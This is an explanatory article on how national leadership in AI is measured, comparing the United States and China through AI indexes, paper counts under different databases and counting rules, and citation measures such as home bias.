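# Measuring national leadership in AI research, and how the idea of an AI race shapes policy

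## What it can mean for a country to lead in AI

National leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is a country's standing among countries in researching, building and using AI systems. Universities, governments, think tanks and newspapers try to measure it, usually focusing on the United States and China, and their rankings often contradict one another.

Even a single report can put different countries first, depending on the measure. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), ranks China first in AI publications, citations of those publications and patent grants. The United States ranks first in "notable" AI models, with 50 in 2025 against China's 30, and has more than ten times as many data centers as any other country. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that American private investment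 in AI was about 23 times China's, but adds that private investment probably understates China's spending, because the Chinese government also invests through state funds. The United States ranks only 24th in the share of people who use generative AI.

All of this can be true at once, since each figure is a count of something different.

### Six things to lead in

"Leading in AI" can mean at least six things: research output, research influence, researchers, the best models, the capacity to build and run models, and use across the economy.

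Research output is the number of papers a country's researchers publish. AI researchers submit papers to journals and to conferences, large yearly meetings such as NeurIPS where reviewers choose which submissions to accept. Many first post a preprint, an unreviewed version, in a free online repository. Counting papers requires a bibliographic database, a catalogue that lists each paper with its authors, their institutions and its references. The AI Index uses an open one, OpenAlex. A country that publishes a lot usually also trains a lot of students, and it has people who can understand and copy what others invent, which is useful to industry and the army. But other countries can use its results too, because papers are public.

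A country has research influence when others build on its work, which is usually measured by citations. In Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*, which *Nature* first ran in August 2019, scientists expected the countries that make the fundamental breakthroughs to shape the field's direction and gain most from it. That may be too hopeful, because influence usually gives a country only a head start. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and Chinese labs have built on it as freely as American ones.

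Leading in AI researchers is different from leading in AI research, because researchers can leave. Much of what it takes to train a large model is never published and is known only to people who have done it. Those people start companies, teach students and sometimes work on defense. A country can train more of them than any other and still lose them to jobs abroad.

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers, its weights, which developers set by training the model on data. To compare models, people run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date. A country whose companies make them collects the revenue and can give its own armed forces first use. The US government's 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from NITRD, the federal program that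 coordinates computing research, listed more efficient manufacturing, finding patterns in intelligence data, and protecting infrastructure among the expected benefits of AI. However, some developers give away part of this advantage by releasing open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, can run or alter them.

The capacity to build and run AI models consists mostly of compute, the computing power available, and the chips, buildings, electricity and money behind it. Compute limits how many experiments a lab can try and how many workers or weapons systems can use a model at the same time. Building it also adds directly to national income. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's projections that rising investment by the big American cloud companies would add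 nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in 2026, while growth in AI capital spending would add less than 0.4 points to China's. Even in this one sense of leadership, a country can be ahead in some parts and behind in others. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from November 2026, credits the United States with roughly seven times China's compute, but China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generating capacity since 2020 and the United States only about 200. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those used in American data centers.

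Most of the hoped-for gains in productivity would have to come from adoption, meaning the use of AI across the economy. A military also gets little from a model that its units can't work into their routines. Adoption depends on mundane things such as digital records. A *Foreign Affairs* article from November 2026, which Minval Politika summarized, describes small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek, a free, open-weight Chinese model that had come close to the best American ones in early 2025. The model didn't help them much because they had no information systems that could collect and process the data it needed. Many medical institutions, especially in the countryside, still kept patient records on paper.

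A country can lead in AI papers without leading in models, and lead in models without leading in adoption, partly because different institutions do the work. By Stanford HAI's count, academic institutions produced about 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations it could identify. Companies made over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and academia working alone made one. A country with large universities and few rich AI companies will therefore look strong in publications and weak in models.

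Some leads in AI reinforce each other. According to The Freedom Frequency, American labs earn far more revenue than Chinese ones, so they can offer higher salaries and more compute, both of which attract researchers, many of them from China. This cycle depends on money and chips and does not require a country to publish the most papers.

### Assigning people and companies to countries

Each of these measures needs a rule for assigning people, papers and companies to countries, and no rule is obviously the right one.

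Most analysts assign research to countries by author affiliation, the institution an author names on the paper. Affiliation shows where authors work, not their nationality, so an engineer who grew up and studied in China adds to the American total while working at a lab in San Francisco and to the Chinese total after moving home. Affiliations are also often missing. The AI Index could not establish a country for about 39% of AI publications from 2024.

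Companies are harder to assign to one country because they have offices in many. Microsoft runs a research lab in Beijing, so a paper from that lab has a Chinese affiliation even though an American company owns the lab. Google owns DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The AI Index lists DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organizations, but it ranks countries by where the authors' institutions are, so the same model can count for Britain, the United States or both.

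International collaboration makes national output harder to count. If a paper has two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution, the AI Index counts it once for the United States and once for China. Similarly, it counts a model for every country with at least one of the model's authors. National totals can therefore add up to more than the actual number of papers or models. Other analysts split the credit between countries, which can change a country's rank even though its research is the same.

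The right way to measure a country's lead in AI depends on the purpose. The physical location of people and machines matters for what a government could commandeer in a crisis, while company ownership matters for who receives the profits.

### China's 2017 plan and the national scorecards

China has made the most explicit bid for national leadership in AI. On July 20, 2017, the State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets out three steps, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020, China's AI technology and applications were to match the most advanced levels elsewhere. By 2025, some of them were to lead the world. By 2030, Chinese AI theory, technology and applications are all to be world-leading, making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center".

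The council set targets for the size of China's AI industry at each step. The core industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and the targets for related industries were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion. The three steps contain no other numerical targets. The council gave no test for "world-leading", so anyone judging in 2030 whether China has succeeded will have to choose one.

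The council had both economic and security reasons. It wanted a new source of growth and help with an aging population. It also described AI as a new focus of international competition, hoped for a first-mover advantage, and planned for civilian and military research to exchange results. The council noted that China already ranked second in the world in scientific papers and in patents, but still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Chinese planners were therefore already distinguishing research output from influence and from the capacity to build in 2017.

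American officials had also been counting articles. For the plan of October 2016, NITRD searched Web of Science, a bibliographic database, for journal articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network" and sorted them by nation. The United States no longer led in the number of articles, or even in the number cited at least once. The search was crude, since plenty of AI research uses neither phrase, but it came nine months before the Chinese plan, so that plan can't have started the practice of comparing countries' AI research.

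Regular scorecards began in 2017, when Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, launched a ranking of how ready governments are to use AI in public services, and Stanford researchers launched the AI Index. It is hard to say whether the Chinese plan prompted either of them. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived the AI Index, gave a different motive in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, saying that people were "flying blind" for lack of data. He also conceded that the first edition was very US-centric. The second edition, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), partly corrected this by adding country-level detail to many of the statistics. It found that Europe, taken as one block, published more AI papers than either China or the United States.

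Other indexes followed, including the Global AI Index from the media company Tortoise in 2019. By September 2025, Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) had compared nine, from publishers including the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Oxford Insights ranking, the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), is now in its eighth edition.

Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, traced the data sources of seven indexes and found that the AI rankings drew heavily on the concepts and data of existing rankings of economic competitiveness and innovation. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Oxford Insights ranking were specific to AI. Erkkilä argues that this borrowing matters for policy because it presents AI as one more competition for talent and growth and leaves little room for ethics or regulation. The criticism fits the readiness rankings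 well but the AI Index less well, since most of its statistics are about AI itself.

### Three questions for any claim to lead

When someone claims that a country leads in AI, it helps to ask what it leads in, by which measure, and for what purpose. A recent example is President Donald Trump's statement at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, when he called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

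Whether a country leads in AI depends on what is being measured. Trump seems to use "superintelligence", which normally means AI that far exceeds human ability, as a name for AI in general. His claim that the United States leads is reasonable if it refers to frontier models, since The Freedom Frequency puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. It would be wrong if it referred to the number of papers or the share of the population that uses generative AI.

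Even when people agree on what leading in AI means, the choice of measure affects the result. The capital expenditure of China's large technology firms will be about one-eighth that of their US counterparts in 2026. The Chinese research team in The Korea Times instead counted all domestic spending on AI, and found that China's was about one-quarter of the United States', at $220 billion against $840 billion. Stanford HAI describes the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country, but the data behind that statement, from a company named Zeki, cover only talent outside China, so they can't show that the United States is ahead of China.

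Purpose matters most for rankings that combine many indicators into one score, because someone has to decide how much each indicator counts. Chatham House (2023) pointed out that Oxford Insights gave the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the rate of internet use. Stanford HAI's country ranking, the *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, has default weights that reflect its team's judgment, but users can set their own. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven indexes and found that China came second in the Tortoise and Stanford rankings but much lower in those from Oxford Insights and the IMF. Tortoise and Stanford give a lot of weight to companies and research, while Oxford Insights assesses whether a government can use AI in public services, and the IMF assesses how well a society would cope with the disruption.

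Trump's purpose in Shenzhen was to argue against international regulation of AI. A lead in frontier models is probably the relevant kind for that argument, because international rules would be most likely to slow those systems down. That lead is of little use to a health minister, who would learn more from how many hospitals still keep their records on paper.

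## Counting a country's AI papers

Estimates of how many AI papers the world published in 2024 range from about 60,000 to more than 900,000. Anyone comparing countries by their paper counts has to make four choices: which database to search, which papers are about AI, which languages to include, and which country gets the credit. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and the citations between them, has several accepted options for each choice, and they give different totals.

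### Databases and languages

No single database covers every AI paper. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, a 2020 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Murdick, Dunham and Melot pooled three databases and found 1.73 million English-language AI articles from 2010 to 2019. Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021, held 90% of them, Dimensions held 65%, and Web of Science held 48%. NITRD searched Web of Science in 2016, so American officials may have been looking at only about half of the field.

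CSET now merges six sources and removes the duplicates. In that collection, Chinese institutions appear on roughly three times as many AI papers as American ones. That lead is in papers of all kinds, and counting only those from the most selective conferences can put the United States first. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (*Identifying AI Research*, 2023) gathered about 88,000 papers from 13 leading AI conferences since 2010, and found an American affiliation on 45% of them and a Chinese one on 25%. Those figures go back more than a decade, so they probably understate China's current share.

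The choice of which languages to include mostly affects China's count. The AI Index covers only English-language papers, so it leaves out work that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET deliberately added China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese-language database. About 21% of the publications in the merged collection, across all fields, have a title or abstract in Chinese, and 15% have no English at all. A count of all the work by China's researchers should include Chinese-language papers, while a count of what the rest of the world can easily read might reasonably leave them out.

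### Which papers are about AI

Most papers don't have a reliable AI label, so analysts need a way to identify AI papers. Schoeberl and colleagues tested four methods on the same 72.6 million publications, all from 2010 or later and with at least one citation link to another publication.

In a keyword search, the analyst picks a list of terms and counts every paper whose title or abstract contains any of them. CSET's list has 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. It includes "deep learning" and "random forest", but also broader phrases such as "image processing" that can match papers with little AI in them. Lists also go out of date. CSET compiled this one in 2019 and 2020, and it does not contain "large language model".

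Software assigns field labels by comparing a paper's text with a description of each academic field and giving the paper a score for each one. The descriptions are based on Wikipedia articles and the academic works they cite. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" was among its three highest-scoring subfields.

A classifier is a model that learns from examples to sort items into categories. CSET's team trained one on papers from arXiv, an online preprint repository where authors tag their own papers by subject and volunteer editors check the tags. The tags therefore record many expert judgments about what AI is. The team used papers from six categories (artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics) as examples of AI and the rest as examples of something else, then ran the classifier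 on papers from outside arXiv. When researchers start tagging new kinds of work as AI, analysts can retrain the classifier on the new tags, which takes much less effort than revising a keyword list. However, the classifier works only on English text.

CSET has mapped more than 120,000 citation clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another heavily. If an older classifier or the keyword list labels most of the English and Chinese papers in a cluster as AI, every paper in the cluster counts as AI. This method includes papers in other languages, because researchers cite across languages. It also misses some AI research, such as a paper on using AI to read X-rays in a cluster that is mostly about ordinary radiology.

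The table gives the results. The last column shows how many of the papers from the 13 leading conferences each method found.

| Method | Papers found | China | United States | EU | Leading conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 14% | 50% |
| Field labels | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 14% | 44% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 16% | 81% |
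| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 15% | 76% |

Three of the four methods found similar numbers of papers, but not the same papers. About 5 million publications counted as AI under at least one method, 2.6 million under two or more, and only 595,000 under all four. The American share is nearly the same under every method, while China's varies by nine percentage points. Language probably explains some of this, since the keyword list includes Chinese terms and the classifier can't use Chinese text. But language can't be the whole explanation, because the citation clusters include Chinese-language papers and give China its lowest share.

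Nearly everything at a leading AI conference ought to count as AI research, but in the conference test keyword search missed half of the papers and field labels missed more. The classifier identified 81%, though this somewhat overstates its performance because many of the same papers were among its training examples. Even a perfect classifier would score below 100%, because a few of the papers are not about AI. For example, the classifier rejected a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, from a conference on the World Wide Web, and most people would reject it too.

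Murdick and colleagues found similar disagreement three years earlier. They compared a keyword search, an earlier version of the arXiv-trained classifier, and a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weigh keywords. All three methods selected just 18.8% of the articles that at least one of them selected. The overlap was higher among the most-cited 1% of articles, but still only 32%. Changing the method or data can also shift the estimated year in which China overtakes the United States.

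Both CSET teams recommend the classifier for English-language papers. It is the best choice for measuring what AI researchers regard as AI. It may be too narrow for a government that wants to know how many of its farm scientists or radiologists use machine learning. Murdick and colleagues accept that the right definition depends on the question.

### Splitting the credit for joint papers

Under full counting, the AI Index's rule, a paper with two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution gives each country one whole credit. Under fractional counting, which divides credit in proportion to the authors, the United States gets two-thirds of a credit and China one-third. Murdick and colleagues left out any paper with authors in more than one of China, the United States and the EU, so this paper would add nothing to either country's count.

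The counting rule can change which country ranks first. For example, out of 100 papers, 36 might have only Chinese authors, 28 only American authors, and 36 might be joint papers like the one above.

| Rule | One joint paper: US | One joint paper: China | All 100 papers: US | All 100 papers: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 64 | 72 |
| Fractional counting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 52 | 48 |
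| Joint papers excluded | 0 | 0 | 28 | 36 |

China leads under full counting and under exclusion, and the United States leads under fractional counting, although nobody has written a different paper.

Joint papers are far less common in real AI research than in this example. Only 4% of the AI articles that Murdick and colleagues examined had authors in more than one of the three regions, so changing the counting rule could not close a gap as wide as the one between China and the United States. The rule matters more for countries that collaborate a lot. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) cites an Elsevier finding that more than half of British research publications, in all subjects, have a foreign partner, so full counting makes Britain look larger than fractional counting does.

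CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, an online tool for comparing countries, also uses full counting, and Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* repeats CSET's counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes fractional shares. Even fractional counting has no good way to credit a researcher who holds posts in two countries, so the credit depends on how the database happened to record the affiliations.

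### Papers with no known country

All of these rules depend on affiliations, and missing affiliations distort the published shares. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers from 2024, and the largest share, 39.3%, was "unknown". China had 17.8%, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%.

A year earlier the unknown share was much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers papers from 2023 and gives China 23.2%, with 20.7% unknown. Anyone who reads the two editions side by side will see China losing more than five percentage points in a year, but this is almost certainly an illusion. To check, one can leave out the unknown papers and work out each country's share of the rest:

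- China in 2023: 23.20 / (100 − 20.65) = 29.2%
- China in 2024: 17.76 / (100 − 39.25) = 29.2%

China's share did not change at all. The American share, which seems to fall from 9.2% to 7.3%, actually edges up from 11.6% to 12.0%. India goes from 11.6% to 12.4%, and Europe from 19.2% to 18.2%. (The published shares add up to exactly 100% even though Stanford HAI counts joint papers more than once, so they seem to be shares of all the credits handed out and not of the papers themselves. The recalculated figures are too.)

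The recalculation assumes that papers with no known country come from the same mix of countries as the others. That may well be wrong, because preprints lack affiliations more often than other papers do, and China's share of preprints is low. Schoeberl and colleagues could not establish a country for 35% of arXiv papers, compared with 23% of their whole collection. They found an American affiliation on 25% of arXiv papers and a Chinese one on 9%.

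But the assumption would have to be very wrong for China to lose first place. In Stanford HAI's published figures, China leads the United States by 10.5 points, and 39.3% of papers have no known country. To overtake China, the United States would need a share of those papers about 27 points larger than China's. Across all of arXiv since 2010, including physics and mathematics, the American lead among papers of known country was about 25 points. If the papers of unknown country were split the same way, China would still be narrowly ahead.

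The rise in unknown papers probably has more to do with OpenAlex than with researchers. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn says earlier studies found its country data about as complete as that of commercial databases, but documents a more recent decline. Other figures in the AI Index also change implausibly between the two editions. Academia's share of AI publications drops from 85% to 68%, and the share of Chinese publications that come from government institutions rises from 7% to 25%. Research systems don't change that fast, so changes in how OpenAlex or Stanford HAI classifies institutions are a more likely cause.

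The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) mistakenly attributes an older figure to the 2026 edition of the index. The 23.2% it gives for China's share of the world's AI publications is the 2023 figure from the 2025 edition. The article puts it next to China's 20.6% share of citations, which does come from the 2026 edition and refers to 2024. The older 23.2% is probably closer to China's true share of publications than the 17.8% that replaced it.

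### How the current totals compare

The OECD also takes its data from OpenAlex, but it uses field labels to identify AI papers. Hung (2025) used the OECD's figures to calculate shares for 2025 in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*: 35.9% for mainland China, 12.4% for the EU, 12.0% for the United States and 9.8% for India. These shares cover only the roughly 51% of AI publications for which OpenAlex has affiliations, so they rest on the same assumption as the recalculated Stanford figures. The 2025 data are also provisional, because databases take months to add new papers.

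Digital Science arrives at a much smaller world total in a July 2025 report by its chief executive, Daniel Hook, which uses the Dimensions database. The company's announcement, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), gives about 60,000 AI publications for 2024, up from just under 10,000 in 2000. China's output "matched" that of the United States, the EU and Britain combined, and 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers.

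Hook must have used a much narrower definition of AI to get such a low total, since Murdick and colleagues found 1.12 million AI articles in Dimensions from the 2010s alone, or more than 100,000 a year. In another Digital Science analysis, *Research on artificial intelligence*, Draux relied on the field labels in Dimensions, and Hook may have done something similar.

Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports that a Shanghai white paper on the use of AI in science credits China with 273,900 AI publications in 2024, or 29% of the world's. That implies a world total of about 944,000. China's papers alone would outnumber all those in the AI Index, which includes only English-language work that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. The white paper's count presumably includes a great deal of biology, engineering and earth science that uses AI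 as a tool. Elsevier's Scopus database gives a total between these two. Times Higher Education reports that Britain's 14,279 AI papers in 2024 were 4.6% of the Scopus total, which implies about 310,000 worldwide.

| Count | Year | World total | China | United States | EU or Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis, Dimensions | 2024 | 60,000 | equal to US, EU and UK together | not given | not given | not given |
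| Stanford HAI, as published | 2024 | 258,000 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% (Europe) | 7.6% |
| Stanford HAI, known countries only | 2024 | not applicable | 29.2% | 12.0% | 18.2% (Europe) | 12.4% |
| Hung, OECD data | 2025 | not given | 35.9% | 12.0% | 12.4% (EU) | 9.8% |
| Yicai, Shanghai white paper | 2024 | about 944,000 | 29% | not given | not given | not given |

China publishes more AI papers than any other country in all of these counts, and came first under all four methods that Schoeberl and colleagues tested. It leads whether the definition is broad or narrow, with or without Chinese-language papers, and under both full and fractional counting. It is hard to think of a reasonable way to count all AI papers that would put the United States first today.

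The size of the lead is much less certain. China's share ranges from 18% to 44%, depending on the count. The ratio between China and the United States is steadier, because missing affiliations affect it less. China has 2.4 times as many papers as the United States in the AI Index, 3.0 times as many in the OECD data, and between 2.7 and 3.4 times as many in CSET's four results. It is therefore safer to say that China has two to three and a half times as many papers as the United States than to give a percentage share. Digital Science's comparison of China with three Western rivals combined is roughly right in the recalculated Stanford figures, where China has 29% and Europe and the United States together have 30%. In the OECD data, China is well ahead of the three, with 36% against 27%.

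The ranking below China depends on the counting method. India is slightly ahead of the United States in the AI Index but clearly behind it in the OECD data. China Daily (2025) reports that the Shanghai white paper also shows India approaching American levels. In all of these counts, India's share has risen substantially from 1.1% of AI papers in 2000. The EU is level with the United States or slightly ahead only when its members are counted together; Germany alone has 2.8%. In 2000, the EU had 29.5% of the world's AI papers and the United States had 27.6%. Stanford HAI's "Europe" looks stronger than the EU partly because it includes non-EU countries such as Britain.

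### Research that nobody publishes

These counts can't include work that companies don't publish. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, many industrial labs are publishing less often or giving fewer details as competition increases. Companies accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, though they make nearly all notable models.

Counting preprints helps to some extent. CSET includes them because private labs often use arXiv to announce results, and at the time of its analysis most of the papers on OpenAI's publications page were arXiv preprints. One of them, about cases where bigger models and more data make performance worse, was among the most-cited computer science papers of 2019. But counting preprints still misses training methods that labs keep as trade secrets.

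This gap probably makes the United States look weaker than it is, since American companies make more of the notable models. Chinese companies and military institutes presumably keep secrets too, though. Hung suggests the gap may explain part of the fall in the American share, from 18.5% in 2020 to 12.0% in 2025. Researchers have been leaving universities for company labs, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

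Adding a few thousand papers of missing research would hardly change a total of 258,000, even if some of them explained how to build the best models in the world. Each paper counts once, so the 2017 transformer paper counts as much as one that nobody has ever cited.

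## Measuring influence through citations and patents

Citations are rough evidence of a paper's influence, because a researcher may cite a paper to criticize it or to please a reviewer. Analysts turn citations into national rankings in at least four ways, and which country ranks first can depend on the method.

### Four ways to count citations

A country's total citations are the citations to all of its papers. Citations per paper are that total divided by the number of papers. A top-percentile share is the country's share of the most-cited 10% or 1% of a year's papers. A top-100 count is how many of the 100 most-cited papers have at least one author in the country.

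Suppose country A publishes 20 papers, two with 40 citations each and 18 with 5 each. Country B publishes 10, one with 100 citations and nine with 5 each.

| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 170 | 145 | A |
| Citations per paper | 8.5 | 14.5 | B |
| Share of the top 10% (3 of 30 papers) | 67% | 33% | A |
| Number of papers in the top 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

Without its most-cited paper, B's average would fall to 5. Real averages are also sensitive to outliers, since a few papers usually receive a large part of a field's citations. Top-percentile shares are less sensitive, because that paper would count the same with 50 citations as with 100. But they favor large countries. A has twice as many top papers as B only because it publishes twice as many papers. In both countries, one paper in ten reaches the top 10%, the rate expected by chance. It therefore helps to compare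 a country's share of top papers with its share of all papers.

### Who leads in AI citations

China has the largest share of AI citations. Stanford HAI puts its share at 20.6% for 2024, compared with 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States.

China does less well on citations per paper. The 2024 shares of citations and publications are hard to compare because so many of that year's papers have no known country, and such papers get few citations. In Stanford HAI's 2023 figures, papers with no known country made up 20.7% of publications but only 7.5% of citations. With those papers excluded, China had 29.2% of the papers and 24.4% of the citations, while the United States had 11.6% of the papers and 14.1% of the citations. The average American AI paper therefore received about 45% more citations than the average Chinese one.

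Hung reports the opposite from the OECD's data, with Chinese papers ahead since about 2019 and averaging 38 citations in 2025, against 15 for American papers. The Chinese average is hard to believe if it refers to papers published in 2025, because Hung downloaded the data in early 2026 and very few papers get 38 citations within a year.

China also leads in the broad group of highly cited papers. In the OECD data for 2025, it has about 48% of the "high-impact" AI papers and 38% of all AI papers, while the United States has 13% to 14% of the high-impact papers and 15% to 16% of all papers. These are shares of the combined output of 11 countries and the EU, not of world output, and Hung counts France, Germany and Spain twice. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* also puts China ahead in the most-cited 10% of papers.

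The United States still leads China in the most-cited AI papers, but its lead has shrunk. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 64 had an American affiliation and 33 a Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI. Over the next three years, the American count fell to 58, 50 and 46, while China's went to 34, 34 and 41. Joint papers count for both countries.

Hong Kong has a separate entry in this ranking, with 15 of the top 100 papers from 2024. Counting its papers with mainland China's would give a total between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers the two share, so by that count China may already have passed the United States.

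Part of the American decline may come from companies publishing less. The number of top 100 papers from industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The top papers of 2023 included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 2. Researchers who test or use a model tend to cite its report, so a place in the top 100 can reflect a popular product as much as a new idea.

Figures for recent years are provisional because of citation lag, the time it takes for other researchers to read a paper, use it and publish their own work. A ranking of 2024 papers rests on their earliest citations, and a paper from January had almost a year longer to collect them than one from December. Even the 2022 list has changed slightly, from 59 American papers in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition to 58 a year later. Poleg stops at 2022 so that each paper has had about three years to collect citations. That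 makes the comparison more reliable but leaves out most of the research on today's language models.

### Citations from home

Citations may overstate China's influence if Chinese researchers cite one another unusually often. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) tested this in *Paper tiger?* on 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals. They collected 202 million citations to those articles from anywhere in Web of Science, and used fractional counting for international papers.

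Large countries will get many citations from home even if nobody favors compatriots, simply because many of the world's researchers work there. Qiu and colleagues therefore needed a benchmark. They assumed that without any bias, each country would supply the same share of an article's citations as it supplies of the world's publications. Citation home bias is the excess over that benchmark:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of world publications

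For China, 57.2% of citations came from within the country, 42.3 percentage points above its implied publication share of 14.9%. For the United States, 37.1% came from within the country, 15.9 points above its implied share of 21.2%. This gap, called home bias, was larger for China than for any other major country, and China had the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. China's bias was already 28.5 points for articles from 2000 and has grown since.

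Qiu and colleagues then adjusted the rankings. They kept all foreign citations but cut home citations down to the benchmark, which amounts to multiplying a country's total by one minus its home bias:

- China: 16.9 million × (1 − 0.423) = 9.8 million
- United States: 81 million × (1 − 0.159) = 68 million

The United States stays first, while China drops from second to fourth, behind Britain and Germany. In citations per paper, China falls from 14th to 20th.

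These rankings are weak evidence of countries' current standing because they combine more than two decades of articles, and older articles have had longer to collect citations. Over that period, China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%. The rankings also cover 20 fields, from clinical medicine to chemistry, so they don't measure AI specifically, and computer science is only one of those fields. Because the sample includes only journals, it leaves out the conferences where AI researchers publish much of their best work.

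Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They randomly rewired the citations among about 45 million publications to estimate how many home citations to expect by chance, keeping each paper's publication year, number of references and number of citations. They then divided the actual home share by the expected one, whereas Qiu and colleagues had subtracted. China's ratio is above 1, so Chinese papers get more citations from home than chance predicts. But the ratio is lower than those of the United States, India, Britain and Germany, and it has been falling.

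Much of the disagreement about the trend could come from whether researchers subtract a country's publication share from its home share or divide the home share by it. If a country's publication share grows from 5% to 20% while its home share grows from 30% to 60%, the difference rises from 25 percentage points to 40, but the ratio falls from 6 to 3. Both measures also depend on a country's size. A country that publishes half of the world's papers can never have a ratio above 2, even if its researchers cite only one another, and a country with very few researchers will rarely have a home share high enough to produce a large difference.

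A measure that depends less on size is how much more likely a paper from home is to cite a country's article than a paper from abroad is. It can be worked out from the figures that Qiu and colleagues give:

| Country | Home share of citations | Implied publication share | Difference | Ratio | Home citing rate ÷ foreign citing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 | 7.6 |
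| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 | about 10 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | about 16 | about 20 |

India and Iran are now both higher than China, so China is no longer the outlier. But it is still far above the United States, which doesn't fit what Deng and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they matched publication years. Citing papers are newer than the papers they cite, and China's share of newer papers is larger, so matching years gives a higher expected number of Chinese citations than using a single share for the whole period.

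### Whether home bias means inflated quality

A large home bias doesn't prove that China's citations exaggerate the quality of its research, because if China leads a specialty, most of the relevant work is Chinese and researchers in that specialty should cite it. But when Qiu and colleagues controlled for specialization across their 20 fields, China's bias remained at least seven times that of the average country. They also found that in home-biased countries, citations from home are less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the article they cite. That is fairly good evidence that some of the home citations have little to do with merit.

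Still, 20 fields are too broad to show specialization within AI. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* finds that China's highly cited work is disproportionately in computer vision, surveillance and industrial applications, while highly cited U.S. work is disproportionately in new deep learning methods, ethics and safety.

Language seems to explain little. Qiu and colleagues controlled for how closely related countries' languages are, and for distance, without shrinking China's bias.

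A better explanation for part of the bias is that foreigners cite Chinese work too little. An earlier paper on chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), compared articles of similar quality by elite chemists outside the United States and found that American researchers were 28% less likely to cite the Chinese ones. The gap was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, and it did not appear for researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China. This points to missing personal connections more than to prejudice. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across all fields. After controlling for distance, it showed that other countries cite American work more than expected and Chinese work less,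 although the preference against Chinese work has weakened.

When foreigners under-cite a country's work, its home share rises even if its own researchers cite it no more than before. If all foreigners cited Chinese work 28% too little, correcting for it would lower China's home share from 57% to 49%, and its bias from 42 points to 34. This applies a result about American chemists far beyond the group studied, but it suggests that under-citation abroad explains a minority of the bias. Under-citation also makes the adjusted ranking too harsh on China, because the adjustment removes surplus home citations without adding the missing foreign ones.

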